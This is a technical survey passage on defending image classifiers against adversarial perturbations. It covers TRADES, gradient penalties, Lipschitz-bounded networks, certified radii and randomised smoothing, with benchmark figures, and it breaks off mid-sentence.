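Reducing natural errors can increase the errors that attacks cause, and vice versa. Suppose the input is a single number and the correct label alternates between two classes in consecutive intervals of width ε. A classifier that follows the labels exactly makes no natural errors, but every input lies within ε of a boundary, so an attacker who can shift inputs by up to ε can flip every answer. A classifier that always gives the same answer is wrong on half of the inputs, but attacks cannot add any errors. Real images need not be arranged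 like this, so the example shows only that a trade-off is possible.

Zhang and colleagues built a training method, TRADES, around this division. Its objective is

min_θ E[ L(f(x), y) + β · max_{‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε} L(f(x), f(x′)) ],

where β sets the balance (the paper writes it as 1/λ). The accuracy term, L(f(x), y), compares the network's output on the unaltered image with the correct label. The stability term compares that output with the output on an altered image x′ and does not involve the label. In practice it is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another.

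If a network gives an image a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", and the worst change within the budget lowers "cat" to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002. If the change lowers "cat" to 60%, the divergence is about 0.23. With β = 6, a common choice, the stability term then adds 1.36 to the loss, compared with 0.11 from the accuracy term. The stability term therefore penalises a change in output well before the label flips. The objective also needs the accuracy term because the stability term would be small for a network that confidently and consistently called the cat a dog.

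Zhang and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with different values of β and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at a budget of 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

A larger network with β = 6 reached 84.9% clean accuracy and 56.6% robust accuracy, compared with 47.0% robust accuracy for the network of Mądry and colleagues under the same attack. When Helland and VanHoudnos set β to 10,000, their network classified every picture as a ship.

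### The link to gradient penalties

The first-order estimate of an attack's damage also describes what adversarial training minimises. Under an ℓ∞ budget, the inner maximum is approximately

L(x) + ε · ‖∇ₓL(x)‖₁,

which is the ordinary loss plus a penalty on the size of the input gradient. Helland and VanHoudnos also show that with the cross-entropy loss, this gradient equals the gradient of the correct class's probability divided by that probability. The penalty therefore weighs most heavily on images that the network is unsure about.

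The stability term in TRADES has no first-order part, because the divergence is zero when x′ = x and positive elsewhere, so its slope at the original image is zero. The TRADES attack therefore has to start slightly away from the image. The term's leading part is quadratic, so it grows with ε² instead of ε. Helland and VanHoudnos derive this part as a penalty on the Jacobian, the table of rates at which every class probability changes with every input value. TRADES thus smooths all of the network's outputs, while the version of Mądry and colleagues mainly smooths the correct class's probability.

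The equivalence holds only where the straight-line or quadratic approximation is accurate. It can fail for the steep sigmoid from the 2018 re-test. When the input is 0.02 above the threshold, the first-order formula predicts that a change of 8/255 will raise the loss by less than one ten-millionth. The actual rise is about 11, because the change crosses the threshold. A gradient penalty at the image is almost zero there. Unless rounding erases the gradient, PGD can cross the threshold in three steps of 2/255, and training then uses the large loss.

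Helland and VanHoudnos compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10. They trained networks either against actual attacks or with penalties derived from the approximations, then attacked each network with 50 steps of PGD and up to ten restarts. The penalties gave some robustness, but less than training against actual attacks, and the lowest clean accuracy. The comparison used one architecture, 15 passes through the data and one strength for each penalty, so better-tuned penalties might narrow the gap.

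### Why single-step training can collapse

A faster version of adversarial training replaces PGD with the single-step fast gradient sign method. To first order, this amounts to the same gradient penalty, but the network can learn to defeat the single-step attack without becoming robust.

Suppose the loss along the attack direction is 20 · s · (1 − s), where s is the fraction of the budget used so far. The loss is zero at the image (s = 0), rises to 5 halfway and returns to zero at the full budget (s = 1). The single-step attack moves directly to s = 1 and produces an example with zero loss, from which the network learns nothing. PGD with steps of a quarter of the budget takes two steps to reach the peak, where the network gives the correct class a probability of less than 1%. The loss is also steep at the image, so a gradient penalty would discourage this shape even though single-step training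 does not.

When Mądry and colleagues trained networks with the single-step attack at large budgets, the networks overfitted to the narrow set of examples that the attack produced, performed poorly on unaltered images and had no robustness to PGD. They described this as label leaking, a term from earlier work. Researchers now usually call the collapse of single-step training catastrophic overfitting. Single-step training was reasonable with smaller budgets, because the loss was often close enough to linear for one step to land near the examples that PGD found.

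The collapse is avoidable in some settings. Helland and VanHoudnos started the single step from a random point and stopped training early, two improvements they adopted from Eric Wong and colleagues. Their network trained with the single-step attack was almost as robust as the one they trained with PGD. The single-step attack is still unsuitable for testing the trained network. Mądry and colleagues cite an earlier paper that reported 70% accuracy on MNIST at a budget of 0.7 after testing only with one step. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every digit into the same uniform grey, so no classifier could be that robust.

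### Robust and non-robust features

Adversarial training also changes which patterns in the image a network uses. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean zero and variance one. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label:

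E[ y · f(x) ] > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation remains positive after the worst change within the budget:

E[ min_{‖δ‖ ≤ ε} y · f(x + δ) ] > 0.

Suppose every cat picture contains a faint chessboard pattern of amplitude 2/255 and every dog picture contains its negative. A network can detect this pattern reliably by combining thousands of pixels, but an attacker can turn one pattern into the other by changing each value by 4/255, half the usual CIFAR-10 budget. The pattern is therefore useful but not robust, whereas the outline of an ear, which might differ from the background by 100/255, would survive the same attack.

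Ordinary training rewards any useful feature, whether or not a person can see it. Adversarial training removes the reward for features that an attacker can reverse. On this account, clean accuracy falls partly because the network stops using some informative features. The account also explains transfer attacks, since two networks that learn the same fragile feature will both fail when an attacker reverses it.

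Ilyas and colleagues supported this explanation with two experiments.

To remove non-robust features from a training set, Ilyas et al. (2019) replaced each image with an unrelated one, which they altered until an adversarially trained network gave it nearly the same representation as the original in the layer before the class scores. They kept the original's label. The new image contained the features that the robust network used, while its other features still came from the unrelated image and had no relation to the label. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with good clean accuracy and considerable robustness. When they repeated the procedure with an undefended network as the reference, the new network also had good clean accuracy but almost no robustness.

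**Keeping only non-robust features.** Researchers altered each image slightly so that an undefended network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, then labelled it with that class. For example, a picture that still looked like a dog to a person might be labelled "cat". A new network trained only on these apparently mislabelled images still achieved good accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the alterations must have contained patterns that help to classify natural images.

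The second experiment is strong evidence that some adversarial changes use genuine regularities in the data, but it does not show that all do. Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network cannot learn anything useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights.

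Researchers also dispute how strange and how useful non-robust features are. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than to patterns that are meaningless to people. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions how useful they are outside the classification task that produced them. If they were as useful as natural image features, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone.

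### Gradients that people can recognise

In an adversarially trained network, the gradient with respect to the input often resembles the object in the picture, whereas in an undefended network it usually looks like noise. A large targeted attack on an adversarially trained network also produces an image that looks like the target class. Researchers call this property perceptually aligned gradients.

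Helland and VanHoudnos started from random noise and ran 2,048 attack steps towards each CIFAR-10 class, with no limit on the total change. Against an undefended network, the resulting images still looked mostly like noise. Against networks with gradient penalties, they contained recognisable parts, such as tyres or antler-like shapes. Against adversarially trained networks, some looked like a whole dog, deer or truck.

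Smoothness alone did not produce this effect. The network that classified everything as a ship was extremely smooth, but its gradients were close to zero and meaningless. TRADES gave the greatest robustness in the comparison but less recognisable images than ordinary adversarial training. Helland and VanHoudnos conclude that a network must change slowly and place its class boundaries sensibly. They judged the images by eye and did not test them with other viewers, so the ranking of methods is tentative.

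Recognisable gradients can also reveal training data. Attacks towards the "horse" class often produced a rider, and about 20% of the horse pictures in the training set contain one. Someone with access to the weights could learn this without seeing the data. Robustness may not always cause such leaks, since Croce and colleagues found that only some robust models leak more private information than standard ones.

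### Scores on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with that of undefended models. For each track, the table shows the most robust entry, followed by the average loss of clean accuracy across all entries. CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy of top entry | AutoAttack accuracy of top entry | Average loss against similar architecture | Average loss against best undefended model |
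|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.3% | 7.6 points | 12.0 points |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 95.5% | 87.3% | 3.5 points | 7.7 points |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 75.1% | 44.8% | 17.5 points | 29.5 points |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 78.8% | 62.1% | 8.5 points | 17.9 points |

All four top entries use MeanSparse (Amini et al., 2024), a step added after training that suppresses small variations of a network's features around their mean. The top CIFAR-10 entry under ℓ∞ is a WideResNet-94-16, a very wide convolutional network, and the top ImageNet entry is a Swin-L, a large transformer. RobustBench lists each model's architecture and any extra training data but not its training compute. Of the 30 ImageNet entries, 29 used no additional data.

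The comparison with similar architectures is a better measure of adversarial training's effect than the comparison with the best undefended model, which also differs in design and scale. It is still approximate, because about half of Bunzel's matches use a related architecture where nobody had published a figure for the exact one. When he restricted the comparison to exact matches, the average loss was 7.9 points on CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ and 14.0 on CIFAR-100. The reference figures also come from different papers and training recipes, and some of the robust models had extra data that the matched undefended models may not have had.

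The loss of clean accuracy from adversarial training has shrunk over time. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models under ℓ∞ attacks average 93.7% clean accuracy, about 6 points below the best undefended model. One model, MixedNUTS, reduces the difference to 4.3 points by combining a robust classifier with an ordinary one.

### Synthetic data and scaling

Training on more images can improve both standard and robust accuracy. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the stability term in TRADES needs no labels, so it can be computed on unlabelled images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes a method in which an ordinary network makes predictions for unlabelled images, and a robust network learns to match those predictions on both the original and attacked versions. Later researchers produced the extra images with generative models, using up to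 50 million synthetic images for CIFAR-10.

Bartoldson and colleagues studied how far this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images from seven generator settings of different quality. They then fitted the loss under attack with the formula

L = A / N^a + B / D^b + E,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. The exponents a and b describe how quickly a larger network or dataset helps, and E is the loss that remains however large both become. The values of B and E depend on how closely the synthetic images resemble real ones. Better images lowered the loss and made it worthwhile to spend relatively more of the compute on data.

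Guided by these results, they trained a network on 300 million synthetic images, using more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. It reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, compared with a previous best of 71%. The current best model is only about one point higher. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024, which could mean that progress has stalled or that researchers have moved on to other benchmarks.

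The fitted formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data of perfect quality. Getting close to that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. The exact figures deserve little confidence because they extend the trend to a billion times more compute than the largest run, and they assume today's training methods and architectures. The measurements do support the narrower conclusion that gaining each further point through compute alone requires a very large amount of it.

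Bartoldson and colleagues also asked people to label images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. They estimate that people would agree with the original label on only about 90% of attacked images, because the attack sometimes changes what the picture appears to show. RobustBench limits the size of changes to images so that the true label is supposed to stay the same, and this result suggests that a limit of 8/255 is sometimes too large for such small pictures. The human study was small, but if its estimate is right, a perfect score would be the wrong target for this test.

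### Attacks outside the training budget

Adversarial training optimises the network for one norm and one budget. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, and it kept 89.3% accuracy under their strongest attack at that budget. Its accuracy dropped sharply when they raised the budget slightly.

Protection can partly carry over to another norm. The same network kept fairly good accuracy under an ℓ2 budget of 4.5. If an attacker spreads that change evenly over the 784 pixels, each pixel changes by 0.16, well within the range the network trained on. But an attacker can also concentrate the change on a few pixels, which training did not cover. Mądry and colleagues used only PGD for this test, so the true accuracy may be lower.

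Defended models look less robust in wider tests. Talluri reports that Dai and colleagues tested 16 defended models in 2023 against nine kinds of attack, each at 20 strengths. Under the most damaging attack for each model, accuracy fell below random guessing. This test is much harsher than a standard one because it covers many kinds and strengths of attack, including some that the models had never trained against. Talluri also tested leading models and found a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness across several norms.

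The natural response is to train against several norms at once. The inner attack searches each allowed set, and the network trains on the most damaging result or on a mixture of results. Each additional norm needs its own search, which adds to an already heavy computation, and the network still trains only on the kinds of change its designers anticipated. Talluri lists worst-case robustness to multiple attacks as the most important open problem in the field and proposes introducing the norms gradually during training, but reports no results for this proposal.

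Talluri describes a 2025 method by Dai and colleagues that continues training the network as new attacks appear and limits how much the class scores may change under attack. This helps the network stay robust to earlier attacks, but does not guarantee robustness to kinds it has not been trained on.

### The lack of a guarantee

PGD finds a high value of the loss but may miss the maximum, so even a very small adversarial loss on an image does not prove that no allowed change could fool the network. The exact inner maximum, if small enough, would prove this. Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for single-layer networks, so no known method can do it efficiently in all cases. A verifier can compute a lower bound instead, but they add that these bounds are often far below the true value, especially when the network was not trained for certification.

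## Lipschitz penalties and Lipschitz-bounded networks

Adversarial training flattens a network indirectly, by training it on attacks. A designer can also control the slope directly. Soft control adds a penalty for steepness to the training loss, but it gives no guarantee, because training may still produce a steep slope wherever that lowers the rest of the loss. With hard control, the designer builds every layer so that the whole network is guaranteed to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, whatever weights it learns.

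### Weight decay and the product bound

The crudest soft control is weight decay, which adds a small multiple of the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Smaller weights tend to give smaller slopes, but the link is weak. In the ℓ2 norm, the Lipschitz constant of a linear layer is its largest singular value, the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector. For example, the 512 × 512 identity matrix has squared weights that sum to 512, and it leaves the length of every vector unchanged. A matrix of the same size whose only non-zero entry is 22.6 has almost the same sum, so weight decay penalises it almost equally, but it stretches one direction 22.6-fold. Many networks also use batch normalisation, which rescales activations to a standard spread and can cancel the effect of smaller weights.

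Finlay, Oberman and Abbasi (2018) used weight decay for all the networks in *Improved Robustness to Adversarial Examples Using Lipschitz Regularization of the Loss*, including the undefended ones. Their undefended 34-layer ResNeXt, a convolutional network, still misclassified 54% of CIFAR-10 test images after changes with an ℓ2 norm of only 0.1.

In the ℓ2 norm, the layer-by-layer bound of Szegedy and colleagues is the product of the layers' largest singular values, provided that no activation function stretches its input:

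Lip(F) ≤ ‖W₁‖ · ‖W₂‖ · … · ‖W_K‖.

For ten layers with a norm of 1.5 each, the bound is 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A network reaches it only if the direction that each layer stretches most is also the one that the next layer stretches most. Suppose odd layers multiply one coordinate by 1.5 and the other by 0.5, and even layers do the reverse. Each pair of layers then multiplies both coordinates by 0.75, so all ten together multiply them by about 0.24, and the bound is 243 times too large.

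The gap is far wider in real networks. Finlay and colleagues calculated product bounds between 10¹² and 10²³, while the steepest slope they measured at any CIFAR-10 test image was 13.7 for the undefended ResNeXt. The true constant lies between the measured slope and the product bound, since the function may be steeper away from the test images. Dividing an ordinary margin by 10¹² gives a safe radius that is correct but too small to be useful.

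### Penalties on the input gradient

A more direct penalty measures the slope at the training images, using either the gradient of the loss or the Jacobian of the class scores. The loss gradient takes less compute but constrains the class scores less. If a ten-class network gives a cat picture a 90% probability of "cat" and 10% of "dog", the loss gradient equals 0.1 times the gradient of the difference between the dog score and the cat score. Penalising it restrains only that difference and leaves the other eight scores free to change.

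Finlay and colleagues trained with the objective

E[ℓ(x)] + ε · E[‖∇ℓ(x)‖] + λ · max ‖∇ℓ(x)‖,

where ℓ is the loss. The middle term is the average gradient penalty implicit in adversarial training, and they obtained it by training on single-step attacks with an ℓ2 size of 0.01. The last term penalises the largest gradient in each batch of 128 images. If 127 images have a gradient of size 1 and one has a gradient of size 100, the average is below 2, so an average penalty hardly registers the steep image, but the maximum is 100. The two additions increased training time by a factor of no more than four.

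They attacked the ResNeXt with PGD on CIFAR-10 and measured these error rates:

| Training | No attack | ℓ2 0.1 | ℓ2 1.5 | ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.1% | 54.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Largest-gradient penalty | 4.3% | 19.1% | 100% | 100% |
| Single-step adversarial training | 3.6% | 13.5% | 99.9% | 98.3% |
| Both | 4.1% | 12.5% | 99.9% | 98.1% |
| Ordinary, with tanh | 4.1% | 24.0% | 87.8% | 73.3% |
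| Penalty, with tanh | 4.2% | 19.6% | 78.4% | 72.5% |
| Both, with tanh | 4.1% | 12.1% | 78.6% | 63.8% |

The penalty alone helped a great deal against tiny perturbations and barely reduced clean accuracy. However, it improved adversarial training by only one percentage point, and neither method protected the network at the larger perturbation budgets.

The apparent robustness at those budgets comes with the tanh layer, which normalises each class score z and then replaces it with t · tanh(z/t), where t is a learned number, so that every score stays between −t and t. The paper's main result, 11 points better than the previous best under ℓ2, is the 78.4% in the sixth row, where the error without tanh is 100%.

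The tanh layer could make these results look better than they are, because it is almost flat for large scores. At z = 5t its slope is about 0.0002, which can leave a gradient attack with little gradient to follow. In a smaller nine-layer network, adding tanh alone left the largest loss gradient unchanged at 13.9 but cut the error at 8/255 from 98.9% to 80.9%. This is consistent with gradient masking but doesn't prove it, since the largest gradient describes only one image. However, a query-based attack on 1,000 images was weaker than PGD, so one common sign of masking was absent.

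An attacker can test this by removing the tanh function, running PGD on the scores that feed into it, and using the resulting images against the full network. Removing tanh doesn't change which score is highest, because the function is increasing and identical for every class. Until someone runs this test, the rows without tanh are the safer evidence.

Finlay and colleagues estimate the Lipschitz constant from gradients at a sample of images. This can only underestimate the constant, so the bounds they present as verifiable guarantees may not hold. A soft penalty therefore needs the same adaptive tests as any other empirical defence.

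Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, classify an image by finding the stored example, or prototype, nearest to its representation. If a change of size r in the representation cannot alter the answer, and the layers that produce the representation have a local Lipschitz constant L, then no image change smaller than r/L can alter the answer. Instead of sampling gradients, they keep L small by adding Gaussian noise to training images and penalising the network whenever the representation moves too far.

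Random noise rarely points in the steepest direction, so Khan and colleagues describe the robustness as empirical. On MNIST, their network kept about 52.9% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.20, while the accuracy of the unconstrained networks collapsed. They also ran the single-step attack and the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a minimal change. These are reasonable first tests, but they do not replace an attack designed for the defence. The adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues was much more accurate at a larger budget.

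### Layers that preserve length

The simplest way to strictly enforce a Lipschitz bound is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value. No layer can then stretch the difference between two images, but most layers will shrink it. If the difference between a cat and a dog keeps 70% of its length at each layer, less than 3% remains after ten layers. The margin and the safe radius shrink as well.

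Orthogonal matrices avoid this because all their singular values equal 1. They rotate or reflect a vector without changing its length. The product bound for ten such layers is 1, so the matrices themselves don't loosen the bound. Gradients also keep their length when backpropagated through these matrices.

The activation function has to preserve length too. ReLU, the usual choice, sets negative values to zero, so it turns the vector (−4, 3), of length 5, into (0, 3), of length 3. Many Lipschitz-bounded networks instead sort the activations in pairs, which gives (3, −4) and keeps the length at 5. Brau and colleagues report that plain stacks of norm-limited ReLU layers cannot even represent the absolute-value function while preserving gradient length. Networks with residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, can use ReLU and still approximate any scalar function with a Lipschitz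 constant of 1.

Designers have several ways to keep the matrices orthogonal or nearly so. Parseval networks, from 2017, penalise the distance between WᵀW and the identity matrix. This is still soft control, because the optimiser gets close to orthogonality without necessarily reaching it. Most later designs compute the layer's weights from a free matrix by a formula that always returns an admissible one. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale the columns of a free matrix θ:

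W = θ · D^(−1/2), with Dᵢᵢ = Σⱼ |(θᵀθ)ᵢⱼ|.

Each diagonal entry of D is the sum of the absolute inner products of one column with every column, including itself. If the columns are (1, 0) and (1, 1), the sums are 2 and 3, so the formula divides the columns by √2 and √3. The largest singular value falls from 1.62 to 1. Columns that overlap shrink more than perpendicular ones, and the learned matrices end up close to orthogonal.

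*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) changes the optimiser instead. An ordinary training step adds a small matrix to the weights, which destroys their orthogonality. The LipNeXt optimiser multiplies the weights by a small rotation, which it approximates with a few terms of a series. After each pass through the data, it resets the weights to the nearest orthogonal matrix.

Convolutions are harder to handle this way. Hu and colleagues prove that a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves length only if its kernel has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a kernel only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. LipNeXt therefore has no learned convolutions. It shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

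Transformers, the architecture behind many leading models, are hard to make Lipschitz-bounded. Their attention layers multiply functions of the input together, so the layers' slope grows without limit as the input grows. Researchers have built Lipschitz versions, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### From margin to certified radius

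The safe radius, or certificate, follows from the Lipschitz constant L in a few steps. Let y be the winning class, j any other class and δ the attacker's change. Write e_y − e_j for the vector with 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere. Its length is √2, and its inner product with the scores is the gap between the two classes. The change in that gap is

|(e_y − e_j) · (F(x + δ) − F(x))| ≤ √2 · ‖F(x + δ) − F(x)‖₂ ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂.

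The first inequality is Cauchy–Schwarz and the second is the definition of L. The answer cannot flip before the gap reaches zero. With a gap of M to the runner-up, every change shorter than

M / (√2 · L)

is therefore safe.

For a margin of 0.5 and L = 1, the radius is about 0.35. In the worst case, a change of that length lowers the winning score by 0.25 and raises the runner-up by 0.25, which makes them equal. The usual test radius for these networks is 36/255, or about 0.14, which requires a margin of 0.20. An image with a margin of 0.5 is therefore certified at 36/255 and at 72/255, but not at 108/255, which is about 0.42.

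An undefended network may have a much larger margin than a Lipschitz-bounded one and still be easier to attack. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but an ℓ2 change of about 0.07 reduces that margin to zero. On the same image, a 1-Lipschitz network has a margin of only about 0.34, which guarantees that no ℓ2 change smaller than 0.24 will alter its prediction.

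A 1-Lipschitz network must be trained to produce large margins, since with tiny margins its certificates are correct but cover radii too small to be useful. A common loss subtracts √2 · L · ε from the correct class's score before calculating cross-entropy, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant and ε is the target radius. For L = 1 and ε = 36/255, this offset is 0.20. If an image has a margin of 0.15, the offset puts the correct class's score 0.05 below the runner-up's, and training keeps pushing the two scores apart.

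### Current certified accuracy

The table gives results that Hu and colleagues compiled for their own network and earlier ones. All certificates are deterministic, unlike those from voting over noise. Cayley layers (2021) and BRONet (2025) are earlier designs with orthogonal layers, and AOL is the column-rescaling method. Tiny-ImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. "Generated" means training also used images from a diffusion model.

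| Dataset | Network and parameters | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Cayley, 21 million | 74.6% | 61.4% | 32.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | AOL, 136 million | 71.6% | 64.0% | 49.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | BRONet, 68 million | 81.6% | 70.6% | 42.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | LipNeXt, 256 million | 85.0% | 73.2% | 43.3% |
| CIFAR-10, generated | LipNeXt, 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 55.8% |
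| CIFAR-100, generated | LipNeXt, 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | LipNeXt, 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | LipNeXt, 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | – |

On ImageNet, a second LipNeXt trained for a radius of 1 has 41.0% clean accuracy and 22.4% certified accuracy at that radius. The best earlier Lipschitz-bounded network in the comparison had 14.2% certified accuracy.

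The choice of layer has only a modest effect on robust accuracy. *1-Lipschitz Layers Compared* (Prach, Brau and colleagues, 2024) examined designs by memory, speed and certified accuracy. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, summarise that comparison as showing quite similar robust accuracy despite large differences in computational requirements. In the LipNeXt paper, seven earlier designs with 59 to 83 million parameters, trained with generated CIFAR-10 images, reach certified accuracies between 76.4% and 78.3% at a radius of 36/255.

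These figures are lower than those for adversarial training. The most robust network on RobustBench keeps 87.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, whereas LipNeXt certifies 55.8% at the slightly smaller radius of 0.42. But AutoAttack accuracy is an upper bound on true robustness and certified accuracy is a lower bound, so part of the gap may come from images that are safe but lack a certificate.

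### What stronger attacks can and cannot do

A valid certificate holds against every attack within its norm and radius, including attacks not yet invented. On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt classifies 92.7% of images correctly and certifies 81.7% at a radius of 36/255. An attack at that radius can succeed on some of the 11% of images that are correctly classified but uncertified, though it cannot reduce accuracy below 81.7%. Soft penalties guarantee no minimum accuracy, so a better attack can reduce the measured accuracy to zero.

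An attacker can still make changes that the certificate doesn't cover. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 covers a change of the same amount to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image only if that amount is less than about 0.65/255. The usual ℓ∞ budget is twelve times larger. The certificate also doesn't protect against rotations or shifts of the whole image.

A faulty program can also issue false certificates. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference code for GloRo, a method that trains networks for certification. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at an ℓ2 radius of 1.58, although adversarial examples existed within that radius.

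Power iteration, a common way to estimate the largest singular value, can make the certified radius too large. It approaches the true value from below, so stopping early underestimates L. If the true constant is 1 and the estimate is 0.8, a margin of 0.5 appears to guarantee a radius of 0.44 instead of 0.35. Other algorithms approach from above, so stopping early gives a smaller but still valid radius. Rounding can also break the theorem's assumptions. Hu and colleagues train LipNeXt with 16-bit numbers to save time, so the validity of its constant depends partly on that arithmetic. Certified networks are therefore still worth attacking, because an adversarial example inside a certified radius reveals an error in the code or its arithmetic.

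### The cost in accuracy and its cause

LipNeXt's 92.7% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 7 points below that of the best undefended model. The loss of accuracy is much greater on ImageNet, where LipNeXt reaches 57.0% and the most robust adversarially trained network reaches 78.8%. Researchers disagree about whether the loss comes from the Lipschitz constraint, the capacity of the networks, or the amount of data.

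Constraining a network to be 1-Lipschitz need not reduce its clean accuracy, since rescaling its scores can lower its Lipschitz constant to 1 without changing any answer. The difficulty is getting correct answers with large margins. Prach and Lampert trained the same 1-Lipschitz architecture on CIFAR-10 with different losses and obtained either 93.2% clean accuracy or 61.7% certified accuracy.

The images in CIFAR-10 are also far enough apart to allow such margins. Finlay and colleagues calculated a Lipschitz constant of 0.364 for the dataset's labels, which implies that the closest two images from different classes are about 2.75 apart in ℓ2. A classifier could in principle give every image in the dataset a safe radius of over 1.3, nine times the usual test radius. This does not show that a network can learn such a classifier or that it would label new images correctly.

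Some researchers have suspected that Lipschitz-bounded networks lack capacity. Hu, Leino and colleagues write in *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (2024) that robustness demands more capacity and more data, and that the leading Lipschitz-bounded networks tend to underfit. Prach and Lampert also suggest, in *1-Lipschitz Neural Networks are more expressive with N-Activations* (2023), that fitting the training data is harder for such networks than generalising.

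Prach and Lampert's later experiments suggest the opposite. A simple 1-Lipschitz network trained for 3,000 epochs without data augmentation achieved almost perfect certified accuracy on the CIFAR-10 training images, even at a radius of 1, but did much worse on test images. Each doubling of the training set added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy, while extra computation alone helped much less.

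They explain this with a constructed example. Each input has 16 large features, each +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. The label is an arbitrary function of the 16 large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always equals the label. With 1,000 training examples, a network can classify perfectly by using the tiny feature, but an attacker can erase that feature. A robust network must learn the label for each of the 65,536 combinations of large features, and the training set covers fewer than 2% of them. On the rest, its accuracy is no better than chance, so its expected robust accuracy is below 51%, although a perfect robust classifier exists.

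CIFAR-10 is less extreme but shares some of this structure. Prach and Lampert decomposed the images into 3,072 principal components, ordered by variance. After they removed the first 512, which left about 2% of the variance, an ordinary network still reached about 85% test accuracy. The first 16 components contain about 72% of the variance, but an ordinary network using only these reached about 43%. Much of the information that generalises well therefore lies in directions along which the images vary so little that a small attack can overwrite it. This evidence for non-robust features is more concrete than the broad definition of Ilyas and colleagues, because it concerns fixed linear directions in the images.

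The LipNeXt results suggest that whether data or network size limits certified accuracy depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-10 without generated images, enlarging the network from 64 to 256 million parameters raised clean accuracy from 81.5% to 85.0% but lowered certified accuracy at a radius of 108/255 from 45.9% to 43.3%. Hu and colleagues attribute such losses to overfitting on a small dataset. With generated images added, the 256-million-parameter network reached 54.9% certified accuracy at that radius. On a 400-class subset of ImageNet, widening the network fourfold raised certified accuracy at a radius of 1 from 22.9% to 30.0% without generated images, so network size was still a limit there.

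## Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing uses a network to classify many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common class. A theorem converts that class's share of the predictions into an ℓ2 radius within which changes to the image do not change the smoothed prediction. The method places no constraints on the network itself, whereas a Lipschitz-bounded network has to keep every layer within its bound.

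The first such guarantees were correct but smaller than necessary. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) traces them first to differential privacy, a theory of how much one person's record can affect a published statistic, and then to Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved a guarantee with the largest radius that the vote share alone can justify.

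### Voting and abstaining

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. The smoothed classifier g gives the answer that f is most likely to give on a noisy copy:

g(x) = the class c with the largest P( f(x + η) = c ), where η is drawn from N(0, σ²I).

Nobody can compute these probabilities exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate them by sampling:

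1. Classify 100 noisy copies of the image and note the most common class, A.
2. Classify another 100,000 noisy copies and count how often the answer is A.
3. From this count, compute a lower bound p on the true probability of A, with 99.9% confidence.
4. If p is above 1/2, return A with the radius σ · Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise abstain.

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. A standard normal variable falls below 2.33 with 99% probability, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.33. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16.

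The last step is cautious. If A gets 40% of the vote and the runner-up 10%, the general form of the theorem gives a radius of

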